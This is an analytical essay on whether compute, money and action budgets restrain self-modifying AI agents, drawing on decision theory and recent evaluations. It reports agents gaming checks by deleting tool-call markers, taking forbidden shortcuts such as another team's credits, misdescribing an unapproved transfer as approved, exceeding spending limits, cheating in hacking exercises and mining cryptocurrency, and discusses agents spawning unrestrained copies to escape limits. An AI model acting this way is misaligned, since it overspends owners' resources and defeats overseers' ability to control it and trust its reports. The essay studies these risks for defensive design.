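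The evidence comes from two small grid worlds and one learning algorithm. Metoyer kept nearly all of the algorithm's settings fixed, including the one that encourages random exploration, which could matter a lot for agents that ended up acting almost at random. The agents could use the reset at any moment, while a real system might make tampering difficult. Metoyer calculated the best possible rewards after the experiments, for an agent that could see the whole grid, though the trained agents saw only a 7-by-7 area. Metoyer made the predictions for the main experiments before the training runs, and reports that 9 of 23 hypotheses failed. Metoyer speculates that language models could run into similar trouble if their training combined a rare task reward with a score they gave themselves, but has no data on this.

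A self-modifying agent could quite easily meet the experiment's conditions. Suppose the coding agent retrains itself each week, and its reward depends on a log of updates published and emails sent. If it can write to the log, it can enter 20 updates and 10 emails without doing any work. The company could copy Metoyer's remedy and penalise the agent for each false entry, but it would have to detect the false entries first. Detection was easy in the grid worlds because tampering was a single labelled action. If the company could recognise every false entry, it would do better to reject them. Otherwise, it would have to keep the log somewhere the agent can't write.

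## Do limits last when an agent can change itself?

A coding agent that can rewrite its own code could raise its target of 20 product updates a week to 2,000. It could also keep the target and build a second agent without one. Even if the company's limits stay unchanged, an agent that makes itself more efficient can do more within them.

### Which agents keep their goals

Omohundro argued that an agent will normally protect its goal, because a future version with a different goal would do less to achieve the present one. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when this is true. At each step in their model, the agent chooses an ordinary action and can also choose a new policy or utility function for the next step. The utility function scores how things have gone on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent can make any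 such change, and it knows which actions change it.

Whether the agent keeps its goal depends on how it values its options. Let *u* be its present utility function, π its present policy, and π′ its policy after a change. *V* is the value of everything that follows, and the discount factor γ < 1 makes later utility count for less.

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with whatever utility function it will have by then.
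- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions. It maximises the expected value of *u* + γ*V*(π).
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts that the changed policy will choose its actions. It maximises the expected value of *u* + γ*V*(π′).

Suppose the coding agent scores 0.8 in a typical week and γ is 0.9, so continuing this way forever is worth 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 8. The agent finds that it can switch to a utility function that scores 1 whatever happens. After the switch, it would stop doing its work.

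| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of switching to "always 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 |

The hedonistic agent switches because it expects a perfect score every week. The ignorant agent expects to keep working either way, so it doesn't care and might make the change by accident. The realistic agent foresees one more week of work and then nothing, which is bad by its present goal.

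Everitt and colleagues proved general versions of all three results. They showed that, for realistic agents, every later version will act as well, by the original utility function, as the first version would have. The proof starts with a version that acts optimally by that function. If a possible successor would do worse after some observation the agent might make, choosing it has a lower expected value, so the agent doesn't choose it. The successor it does choose therefore acts optimally too, and the same reasoning applies to each later change.

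Hibbard had already shown, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), that an agent won't change its utility function if it modifies itself only when it strictly gains. Everitt and colleagues' theorem also covers agents that modify themselves when they have nothing to gain or lose.

A realistic agent with a homeostatic goal of 20 updates a week would therefore keep the target at 20, because a version that aimed for 2,000 would do badly by the current target. But it would protect a mistaken target just as firmly, so if somebody typed 200 instead of 20, the agent would have a reason to resist the correction. The theorem also covers only changes to the agent itself, so an agent could still leave its target alone and enter 20 false updates in the log.

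The theorem is about perfectly rational agents, and Everitt and colleagues present it as a guide to what designers should aim for. A language model that retrains itself every week may not compare its possible successors in this way. Its goal could drift because of its training data, even if the model never chose a new one.

### Limits inside and outside the goal

The theorem protects only what is in the utility function. Suppose the agent's goal is to fix as many bugs as possible, and a gateway stops it after 100 GPU-hours a week. The cap is not part of the goal, so a realistic agent has no reason to preserve it, and if the cap is binding, it is an obstacle to the goal.

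Self-improvement can increase what an agent would gain by exceeding a resource cap. If *x* GPU-hours yield work worth 40√*x* dollars, one more hour is worth 20/√*x* dollars. The shadow price of a 100-hour cap is therefore $2 an hour. If the agent becomes twice as productive, the shadow price rises to $4 an hour, and the agent would gain twice as much by exceeding the same cap.

The company could instead put the limit inside the goal, for example by giving the agent a score of zero for any week in which it uses more than 100 GPU-hours. A realistic agent would keep that rule. But a rule can stop restraining an agent even if the agent keeps it. The agent that paid $2 per hour went from 100 hours to 400 when its productivity doubled, although its goal hadn't changed.

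The two kinds of limit also fail for different reasons. A hard cap fails if the agent gets past the gateway, whatever its goal is. Even when the gateway works, a limit written into the goal fails if retraining changes the goal or if the wording leaves something out. A company that uses both is protected unless both fail at once, but a clever enough agent whose goal had changed might then try to get past the gateway.

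### The unrestrained copy

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a problem with restrained agents in a discussion with Pihlakas. He imagined an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and is also "lazy", meaning that it slightly dislikes every thought and action. It won't build a fortress around the bin to make the number a little more certain, because that is too much work. But with almost no effort, it could rent a server, copy its code and trained model onto it, and delete the part that makes the copy lazy. The copy would then work tirelessly on the fortress, giving the original that small gain in certainty.

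Byrnes thought the same would happen if other goals, rather than laziness, kept the AI from overdoing things. The AI could pursue those goals while the copy built the fortress.

This is consistent with Everitt and colleagues' theorem because the original AI keeps its goal, including its laziness. It builds the copy because its goal counts only its own effort. Suppose extra checking would raise the chance of making exactly 100 paperclips from 99% to 99.99%, a gain of 0.0099, but the AI scores the effort of checking at −0.05. It scores the effort of setting up a copy at −0.001.

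| Who does the checking | Gain | Effort counted | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI itself | 0.0099 | 0.05 | −0.0401 |
| A copy, whose effort doesn't count | 0.0099 | 0.001 | +0.0089 |
| A copy, whose effort counts | 0.0099 | 0.051 | −0.0411 |

Pihlakas agreed that this could happen, and said that homeostatic goals are necessary for safety but not sufficient. He disputed several steps, though. He argued that making a copy has consequences for the main agent, which is responsible for whatever the copy does, and that nobody should be allowed to release agents that get out of control. He also said that an agent should have many goals, so it would care if the copy's fortress interfered with its other goals, and that putting ever more resources into one wall is wasteful when they could serve another goal.

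The argument about cost is weak for the company's coding agent, which can rent a GPU for $2 an hour and routinely starts other agents. Responsibility for its copies would restrain the agent more, but only if somebody builds it into the agent's score. A court can fine the company, but the agent has nothing to lose unless its goal includes the consequences of what its copies do.

Having many goals helps when the copy's work affects something the agent has a target for. An agent that also has to keep wire in stock will object if the fortress blocks deliveries of new wire. But if the copy takes over strangers' computers, that may not affect any of the agent's targets.

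Pihlakas also distinguished homeostasis from laziness. Byrnes's AI had a limit on effort, and it could still get what it wanted by building a copy without that limit. A target for results is harder to leave out. If the coding agent wants the company to publish 20 updates a week in total, it gains nothing from a copy that publishes 2,000. But an agent that wants to be more certain of its 20 could still build a copy to check them, so the problem remains for goals that reward certainty without limit.

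### What a limit has to count

The table suggests a way to meet Byrnes's objection, which is to count the work wherever it happens. For the coding agent's weekly budgets, that means counting at least the following:

- **Copies and other agents it starts.** They have to draw on the original's budget, and so do any agents that they start in turn.
- **Successors.** A rewritten agent should inherit what is left of this week's budget. If each new version gets a fresh 100 GPU-hours, the agent can refill its budget by changing one line of its own code.
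- **Hired services.** If the agent pays a mailing company $20 to send 10,000 emails, it has spent $20 and taken one action. The action budget has to include the 10,000 emails.
- **Gifts and borrowed resources.** A customer might lend the agent a computer, or a free trial might include 50 GPU-hours. Neither shows up as a purchase.

A gateway can limit an agent's copies and successors as long as they need it to get computing power. Services the agent hires are harder to limit, because the gateway can track a payment to a mailing company, for example, but not what the company does with it. The gateway could allow payments only to approved suppliers that report what they did. Gifts may bypass the gateway altogether.

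A limit in the agent's goal could in principle cover all the computing that anyone uses because of the agent, but that is too broad to work with. It would include even the small amount of computing a customer uses to open one of the agent's emails, or a competitor uses to respond to a new feature. The designer has to exclude some computing, and Byrnes's objection applies to whatever is excluded.

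### Would an agent hold back from improving itself?

People who build a more powerful agent may not be able to control it. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans argued that an AI would face the same risk. The paper starts from an imaginary economy in which anyone can take everything that weaker parties own. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips enters with no strength, but it can spend resources to become stronger. If each increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses, the AI ends up taking everything.

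Gans further assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that only an AI specialising in gaining power can gain it at the greatest rate. If the paperclip AI switched on such a specialist, the specialist would be stronger and would pursue power rather than paperclips, so it would take the paperclip AI's resources. The paperclip AI could then make no paperclips, so it leaves the specialist off and makes the paperclips it can.

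The parent AI would still switch on AIs that specialise in research, because they don't gain power directly and it can withhold resources from them. Like its parent, and for the same reason, a research AI wouldn't switch on an AI that specialises in gaining power.

The paperclip AI might try to give the specialist a better goal, such as handing over everything it acquires. Gans doubts this would work, because the specialist could never be sure its job was finished and being switched off is irreversible, so it would have a reason to keep gathering power.

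The argument depends on the first assumption. Gans accepts that if an AI can improve itself and still commit to its original goal, the result fails and the AI may take everything. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent does that, since it can choose any successor and picks one that serves its goal. Byrnes's AI comes close by copying its own trained model, which already has the right goal. Today's self-modifying coding agents mostly edit their own code rather than switch on specialists with other goals, so they don't fit Gans's assumption well.

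Even if Gans is right, the AI he describes would refrain only from gaining the power to take things by force. It would still do research, including research into how to do more with the same computing resources.

Buteau's *The Explosion Afraid of Itself* describes a brake that would also apply to an agent's research on itself. It is for agents built on active inference, a theory from neuroscience. Such an agent picks the plan with the lowest "expected free energy", which has two parts, risk and ambiguity. Risk is how far the results the agent predicts are from those it prefers, and ambiguity is how unsure it is of what it would observe. To judge a change to itself, the agent has only its present model to predict how the changed version would see and act. Bigger changes make this prediction less reliable, and that uncertainty counts against them.

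Let *d* be the size of a small change to how the agent perceives the world. Buteau derives a minimum ambiguity cost of *C* × *d*², where *C* is a positive constant, so a change twice as large has a minimum cost four times as high. If the agent makes ten equal changes in the same direction, each takes it further from the version doing the predicting, and the minimum costs add up to

1 + 4 + 9 + … + 100 = 385

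times the cost of the first. A change in the agent's preferences adds to risk instead, because the changed agent would steer towards results that the present one doesn't want.

Buteau checked the mathematics on simulated agents with between 28 and 1,738 parameters, far fewer than the billions in a language model. As predicted, the ambiguity cost rose with roughly the square of the change. But the simulations measured the cost an agent would foresee, and Buteau leaves open whether an agent would turn down a change because of it.

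The brake also resists change in every direction, so it helps only if the agent has good preferences to begin with. It weakened by a factor of 100 to 400 in simulated agents that were "desperate", meaning they expected to fall far short of what they wanted. Buteau regards this as appropriate for a well-meaning agent in a crisis, but it could be a problem for budgets, because an agent with a target it can't reach within its cap may be desperate every week. Buteau adds that current deep learning systems don't have the architecture the argument needs.

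### The same budget buys more each year

Suppose the agent keeps its goal, builds no copies and never exceeds 100 GPU-hours a week. It uses some of those hours to make itself more efficient, and every three months it halves the computing it needs for a typical task.

| Months | GPU-hours per task | Tasks a week under the 100-hour cap | Cap that would allow 100 tasks a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 hours |
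| 3 | 0.5 | 200 | 50 hours |
| 6 | 0.25 | 400 | 25 hours |
| 9 | 0.125 | 800 | 12.5 hours |
| 12 | 0.0625 | 1,600 | 6.25 hours |

After one year, the agent does 16 times as much on the same budget, and after two years 256 times as much. The bound on harm is *m* × *B*, where *B* is the budget and *m* is the most harm the agent can do with one GPU-hour. After the first year, *B* is still 100 GPU-hours, but *m* may have risen 16-fold.

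The agent can also finish larger projects between reviews. At the start, a project that needs 1,600 GPU-hours takes 16 weeks, so a company that reviews the agent every week has 15 chances to stop it. A year later, the same project needs only 100 GPU-hours and fits between two reviews.

The other budgets hold up better. A $500 cap still limits the company's direct loss to $500, although the money buys more AI work if that work gets cheaper. A cap of a thousand emails still applies however little computing the agent uses to write them. The agent may write more persuasive emails, but it can't reach more people without taking more actions.

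The company could lower the compute cap as the agent improves. After each change, it could run the agent on a fixed set of tasks and cut the cap in proportion to the computing saved, though this would miss any improvement on other tasks. It would also remove most of what the company hoped to gain from self-improvement, so the company might lower the cap more slowly and do more reviews.

### How fast AI research is speeding up

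The three-month halving is only an illustration. There is good evidence that AI is improving fast, but most of it measures what new models can do without holding the amount of computing fixed. For example, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models and concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Newer models may use more computing, so an agent with a fixed budget could improve more slowly than the models do.

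AI is also speeding up the research that makes AI better. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

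A fixed cap on computing loses its effect much faster if research speeds up. If the computing an agent needs per task halved every six months, the agent could do 4 times as much work under the same cap after a year. If research went twice as fast, so that the halving took three months, it could do 16 times as much.

METR's estimate is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

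Whether a compute cap would slow such research depends on how much the research relies on experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing to test their ideas. Taking this into account, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50% and concludes that the case for restricting research computing is stronger. The argument uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

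software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

In this model, if AI multiplies research labour by four and computing grows to match, progress is four times as fast. If a cap holds computing constant, progress is still about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55), so the cap removes much of the acceleration but not all of it. A cap on the coding agent might slow progress somewhat more, because its 100 GPU-hours must cover its thinking as well as its experiments.

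A company that plans to tighten its caps once AI starts to speed up its own development could notice the speedup late. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for such a speedup. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Early in November 2026, Anthropic stated that it might soon meet the threshold, but Cotra read METR's report as showing that it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

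### What the Darwin Gödel Machine changed

The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its scores on both SWE-bench and Polyglot, a set of coding tasks in several languages, without retraining its model. Its Polyglot score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. But these results don't show how much it could improve under a fixed budget, because Zhang and colleagues didn't hold the computing per task constant. Some changes gave the agent better editing tools, while others used more computing by having it attempt a problem several times and call a model again to pick the best answer. A tight cap on computing per task might have prevented some of those gains.

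The improvements carried over to other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks in the original agent and 59.5% in the improved one. OpenAI's o3-mini went from 23% to 33%. So a company that switched its agent to a safer model would still have any changes, good or bad, that the agent had made to its own code.

The Darwin Gödel Machine works differently from all three of Everitt and colleagues' agents. A fixed program tests each new version and archives any that can still edit code, and no agent decides whether a change serves its present goal. Versions with higher scores are more likely to produce the next ones. A limit therefore survives only if the versions that keep it score well enough on the test, or if it is somewhere the agents can't edit. Ashby's homeostat had a similar weakness, because it kept any setting that brought its magnets back into range.

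Zhang and colleagues saw what this can lead to in a separate experiment. Their agents sometimes wrote a made-up tool call and its result as text, without running the tool. To get the system to fix this, the researchers added markers to the record whenever an agent really used a tool. A checking program looked for those markers in text the model had written itself, which would show that it was imitating a tool call. The researchers hid the checking program from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

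In 150 rounds, the best honest solution scored 1.67 out of 2. Another agent scored a perfect 2 after only two changes without solving the problem. It removed the markers from the record, so the checking program found nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that agents evaded the check more often when the checking program wasn't hidden from them.

The agent may not have intended to cheat. The comments in its new code describe the change as a switch to a more structured record, which programmers ordinarily do. The system would have favoured the change either way, because the score went up.

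The agent changed the evidence that the checking program relied on, without touching the program itself. A budget has the same weakness if the agent's own code reports how many GPU-hours it has used, because a rewrite that drops some of the reports would make its usage look lower than it is. The company can avoid this by getting usage figures from the cloud provider or the gateway. GuardrailLoop went further and kept the goal, the test and the budget in a policy that its planner couldn't write to.

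Zhang and colleagues also kept the search fixed, including the rules for choosing which agents to build on. Newer systems keep less fixed. Ren and colleagues describe the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which favours agents whose whole line of descendants looks promising, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a problem. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the agent in Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. If the company has put the budget check in that procedure, the agent can edit the check too.

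## Do budgets push agents to get round them?

An agent that can edit its own budget check may have no reason to do so. It has a reason only if the cap stops it from doing something that would advance its goal, and the more the cap limits its progress, the stronger that reason is. The cap's shadow price measures this effect as the extra progress the agent could make with one more unit of budget.

### Slack and binding caps

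Suppose the coding agent has a set list of bugs to fix this week, which takes 60 GPU-hours. Under a 100-hour cap, it finishes with 40 hours to spare, so a 101st hour would be worth nothing to it. The cap is slack and its shadow price is zero. If the company lowers the cap to 50 hours, the agent has to leave some bugs unfixed. The cap is now binding, and its shadow price is the value to the agent of a 51st hour.

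An open-ended agent's list never ends, so almost any cap on its computing is binding.

The value of one extra unit of a resource can understate an agent's incentive to get round its budget. Suppose a task is worth 100 points to an agent, and the agent has a 0.2 chance of finishing it within its cap. With 35 more GPU-hours, the chance would be 0.9. One extra hour might be useless, but all 35 would raise the expected score from 20 to 90.

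The company could try to deter the agent with a penalty. Say the company has a 10% chance of catching an agent that gets round the cap, and the agent keeps its task points even if caught.

| What the agent does | Expected points from the task | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays within the cap | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Gets round it, with a penalty of 500 | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| Gets round it, with a penalty of 800 | 90 | 80 | 10 |

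The break-even penalty is 70 ÷ 0.1 = 700. A penalty of 800 therefore works, but 500 fails because the agent still does better by getting round the cap.

That figure depends on the chance of detection. If the agent rewrites itself and gets better at hiding, so the company catches only 5% of attempts, the break-even penalty doubles to 1,400 points and the 800-point penalty no longer deters it. If the gateway's records let the company catch half of all attempts, 140 points would be enough.

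An update process that keeps the best-scoring versions can favour evasion, as it can overspending, even if no agent makes such a calculation. If the company deletes every version it catches, a version with a 10% chance of being caught each week still has about a 35% chance of lasting ten weeks.

### Agents that treat a limit as an instruction

All of this assumes that the agent sees the cap as an obstacle to its goal. An agent could instead treat the cap as part of what its employer asked for. Somebody sent to buy a present for under $50 doesn't think that buying a $200 one would do the errand better. An agent trained to think like this regards going over budget as doing the work wrong. It sees no value in extra resources it isn't allowed to use, and it doesn't weigh the penalties for using them.

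This is a good reply, and it moves the question to what training produces, on which the evidence is mixed. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, the same 76 prompts at 16 points in its training. The prompts test for reasoning about things like avoiding shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted behaviour. Such reasoning appeared in 25.0% of answers before reinforcement learning, 46.1% early in reinforcement learning and 11.8% at the end. The study measured written answers, not actions, and the two models that graded the answers agreed on only about 69% of them.

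*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four pairs of open models before and after training in reasoning. Specification gaming means scoring well in a way that nobody intended, such as logging an invalid sale to reach a quota. In every pair, the model trained in reasoning gamed its tasks more often, by between 32% and 170%.

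One of those pairs was the 32-billion-weight version of OLMo-3. In preliminary results from Alparslan and colleagues, that version's share of instrumental answers fell from 35.5% to 22.4%. So the same training seems to have made the model express fewer worrying plans while gaming its tasks more. A company that used a questionnaire to check its agent's attitude to limits could easily get the wrong answer.

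An agent that retrains itself also goes through this kind of change repeatedly, so it may treat its cap as an instruction in January but not in March.

### Instrumental Choices

The most useful experiment on the incentive itself appeared in May 2026. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven office-style tasks in simulated workspaces, with policies, logs and tools to read and use. Each task had an official route and a shortcut. Three of the tasks were about resources:

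- Keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. The shortcut was to take another team's credits without the finance department's approval.
- Submit a training job before a deadline, with a limited quota of GPUs. The shortcut was to use an account that the agent had not been assigned.
- Save the progress of a training run before a cost control shuts it down. The shortcut was to interfere with the control.

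The other four involved auditing a ledger, releasing software during maintenance, finishing an analysis on a machine due for shutdown, and handing over support tickets. The researchers wrote eight versions of each task and ran every model three times on each version, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program scored most runs by checking what had changed in the workspace rather than relying on the agent's own account.

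Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The published differences between versions give these counts.

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with success described as critical | 4 |
| The same, with critical and existential stakes | 3 |
| Rules about the shortcut left vague | 14 |
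| Shortcut allowed | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless for the task | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The 5.1% includes 18 runs in which the agent was allowed to take the shortcut and 14 in which the rules were vague. In the five versions that clearly forbade the shortcut, the agent took it in 54 of 1,050 runs, which is also 5.1%.

Two comparisons support the idea of a shadow price. When the shortcut was allowed, agents took it 17 times if it helped with the task and once if it didn't, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Blocking the official route raised the rate from 1.9% to 17.6%. A blocked route is like a binding cap, because the agent can't finish the job by permitted means.

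Raising the stakes did not make agents get round the limit more often. This is only weak evidence against the theory that a more valuable task gives an agent more reason to do so, because the official route was open in those versions. Agents nearly always finish when that route is open, so a shortcut could barely improve their chance of finishing, however valuable the task. No version combined critical stakes with a blocked route. Telling a model that its task is critical may also not change how much weight it gives to finishing.

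Even when the official route was blocked, agents took the shortcut in fewer than one run in five. Rates varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%. Together they accounted for two thirds of all cases. The other eight models took it in 2.2% of their combined runs.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. In one run of the budget task, GPT-5.5 was still 500 credits short after trying the permitted steps, so it reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1, in the same position, took the credits and noted that the finance department could sort it out afterwards.

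GPT-5.5 behaved as one would expect of an agent that treats limits as instructions. But each model did only 21 runs with the route blocked. A model that took the shortcut in 10% of such runs would have about an 11% chance of never taking it in 21, so finding no shortcuts here doesn't rule out a rate that would matter over thousands of jobs.

The researchers also had three models read the records of the 86 cases. This audit confirmed that in 83 of them the agent had taken a shortcut to finish its task. In 74 of the 83, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy document before acting. A few agents then misdescribed what they had done, including one that called an unapproved transfer "finance-approved".

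Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against the user. Most of these agents seem to have been trying to finish an ordinary job and to have taken a shortcut when the proper way failed. That is less alarming than a general tendency to acquire resources, though the other team still loses its credits.

The kind of limit also mattered. The budget shortfall, the maintenance task and the machine due for shutdown produced 73 of the 86 cases. The other 13 came from four tasks, including the GPU quota and the cost control. The tasks were short and simulated, so a company can't use these rates to predict how often its own agent would do the same.

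### Later tests of cheating

No later study has measured budget evasion at this scale, but several have measured cheating more generally. Britain's AI Security Institute gave models hacking exercises with rules about what they could touch. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to break the rules at least some of the time. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, there were five models, and GPT-5.4 tried to break the rules 14.1% of the time. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than others, and the institute thinks training matters more than raw ability.

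The most striking case came from an exercise that the institute had made unsolvable by mistake. The model was so persistent that it tried to get into the institute's own systems and set off a security alert, though it did no damage. As with the blocked route in *Instrumental Choices*, the model couldn't succeed by the permitted route, so it looked for another.

When the institute asked models about their cheating afterwards, the models didn't reliably admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. So a company can't rely on asking its agent whether it kept to its budget.

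Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, which is quite close to a budget problem, someone asks an agent to free up space in shared storage. In one run, the agent deleted a large file that another team was still using.

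| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash also appear in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). They are imprecise, and according to Faisal, Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%.

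These results show that the choice of model still matters a great deal. A company that switched its coding agent from GPT-6.2 Astra to Gemini 3.8 Flash to save money would get a model that cheated almost 80 times as often in Gray Swan's scenarios. The tests differ too much to show whether agents have become more or less likely to evade limits since May.

Cheating can also spread between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

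Labelling a cheat as rejected in the record didn't help much, as most agents still copied it. The habit also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

Vaid's agents cheated on automatic checks, and budget evasion may spread less easily than that. The result is still worrying for self-modifying agents, because many of them learn from logs of earlier versions. If one version gets round its cap and the log records how, later versions can read the method there. A gateway that refuses the attempt stops the agent from exceeding the cap, but the log may still describe what the agent tried.

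### A subscription limit and a second bill

A well-documented case from July 2026 shows what this can look like outside a test. dev112's *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026) describes how a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, split a large job of analysing images and videos among ten sessions. All ten ran on a flat-rate subscription and were told to keep working until they had finished.

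One session used up its subscription allowance, which would not renew until 25 July. It could have stopped, but it continued through a second route that charged for every request. On 19 July it made 1,917 requests, which cost about $453. It also ran up charges with a second provider, but the user can't separate those from the normal costs of a product that used the same account.

The user had set a monthly limit of $600 with OpenAI, with alerts at 80% and 100%, but the July bill was $812.47. The limit behaved like an alert, and the user doesn't know why it didn't hold. The paid requests weren't in the session's own request log, and the user found them on the billing page.

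This is one person's account, though billing records and transcripts support it. The instructions listed several things the sessions must not do, but they didn't mention the paid route because it hadn't occurred to the user that a session might use it, so this isn't a clear case of disobedience. It is closer to the version of *Instrumental Choices* with vague rules, in which agents took the shortcut more than three times as often as when the rules clearly forbade it.

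The subscription limit stopped the session from using more of the subscription, but it also moved the work from a fixed-price route to one that charged for each request. A cap on one resource can therefore increase the use of another if the agent can substitute one for the other. A tight cap on GPU-hours could likewise lead the company's coding agent to spend more of its money budget, because it can pay another firm for computing.

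The case resembles the RSIGym run in which Claude Opus 5 used credentials it had found. It is hard to say how common such behaviour is. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, and a language model classified 49 of them, or 1.4%, as misuse of credentials. Nobody has verified the complaints or knows how many runs went without incident, so the 1.4% can't be read as the risk per job.

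Alibaba's ROME, another coding agent, took resources when, as far as its developers report, no such limit was in its way. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how it mined cryptocurrency on some of the GPUs provided for its training, which none of its tasks called for. The developers found this through security alerts and regard it as a side effect of reinforcement learning. Since they don't attribute it to a budget, the case is evidence that agents sometimes take resources unasked, but is little evidence of whether caps provoke them to do so.

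None of these cases is the same as ignoring a budget, as Ramp Labs' agents did, or as wireheading.

### Looser caps, ways to ask and limits on credentials

A company can reduce the pressure in several ways. The worked example, in which getting round the cap was worth 70 points, gives a rough idea of how each would help. The figures in the table are invented, and the last column again assumes a 10% chance of catching the agent.

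| Remedy | Gain from getting round the cap | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 700 |
| A looser cap, which raises the chance of finishing within it from 0.2 to 0.6 | 30 | 300 |
| 60 points for an honest report that the agent couldn't finish | 28 | 280 |
| Credentials kept out of reach, so that only one attempt in ten works | 7 | 70 |

**Looser caps** are the simplest remedy, and they make sense when the company has set a cap too low by mistake. If the week's bugs take 60 GPU-hours, raising the cap from 50 to 65 removes the incentive to get round it. Raising the cap helps much less with an open-ended agent. For the agent whose work is worth 40√*x* dollars for *x* GPU-hours, raising the cap from 100 hours to 400 halves the shadow price, from $2 an hour to $1, but quadruples the bound on the harm the agent can do.

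There is also some evidence that letting models reason for longer doesn't make them game their tasks less. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested this, every model gamed its tasks somewhat more often on average with longer reasoning, though for half of the models the difference was small enough to be chance.

**A way to ask for more budget** helps only if the agent uses it and sometimes gets what it asks for. Ramp Labs' agents had this option and never used it. In the budget task in *Instrumental Choices*, agents could request an extension, and some took the other team's credits after asking without success. If a company approves requests too readily, the agent has a reason to inflate its forecasts.

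An agent that can report being blocked has an acceptable way to finish without more resources. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested this in a follow-up with the two Gemini models and the three tasks that had produced the most cases. With the official route blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When they could file a report that counted as completing the task, they took the shortcut in 4 of 18 runs, and the other 14 ended with an accepted report. In one of the four shortcut runs, the agent also filed a report, but only after taking the shortcut.

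Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models facing impossible tasks that they could give up or skip the part they couldn't do. This sharply reduced gaming by OpenAI's and xAI's models, but left gaming by the other models unchanged or slightly higher. The option worked best in a data-entry task, where the gaming rate fell below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%.

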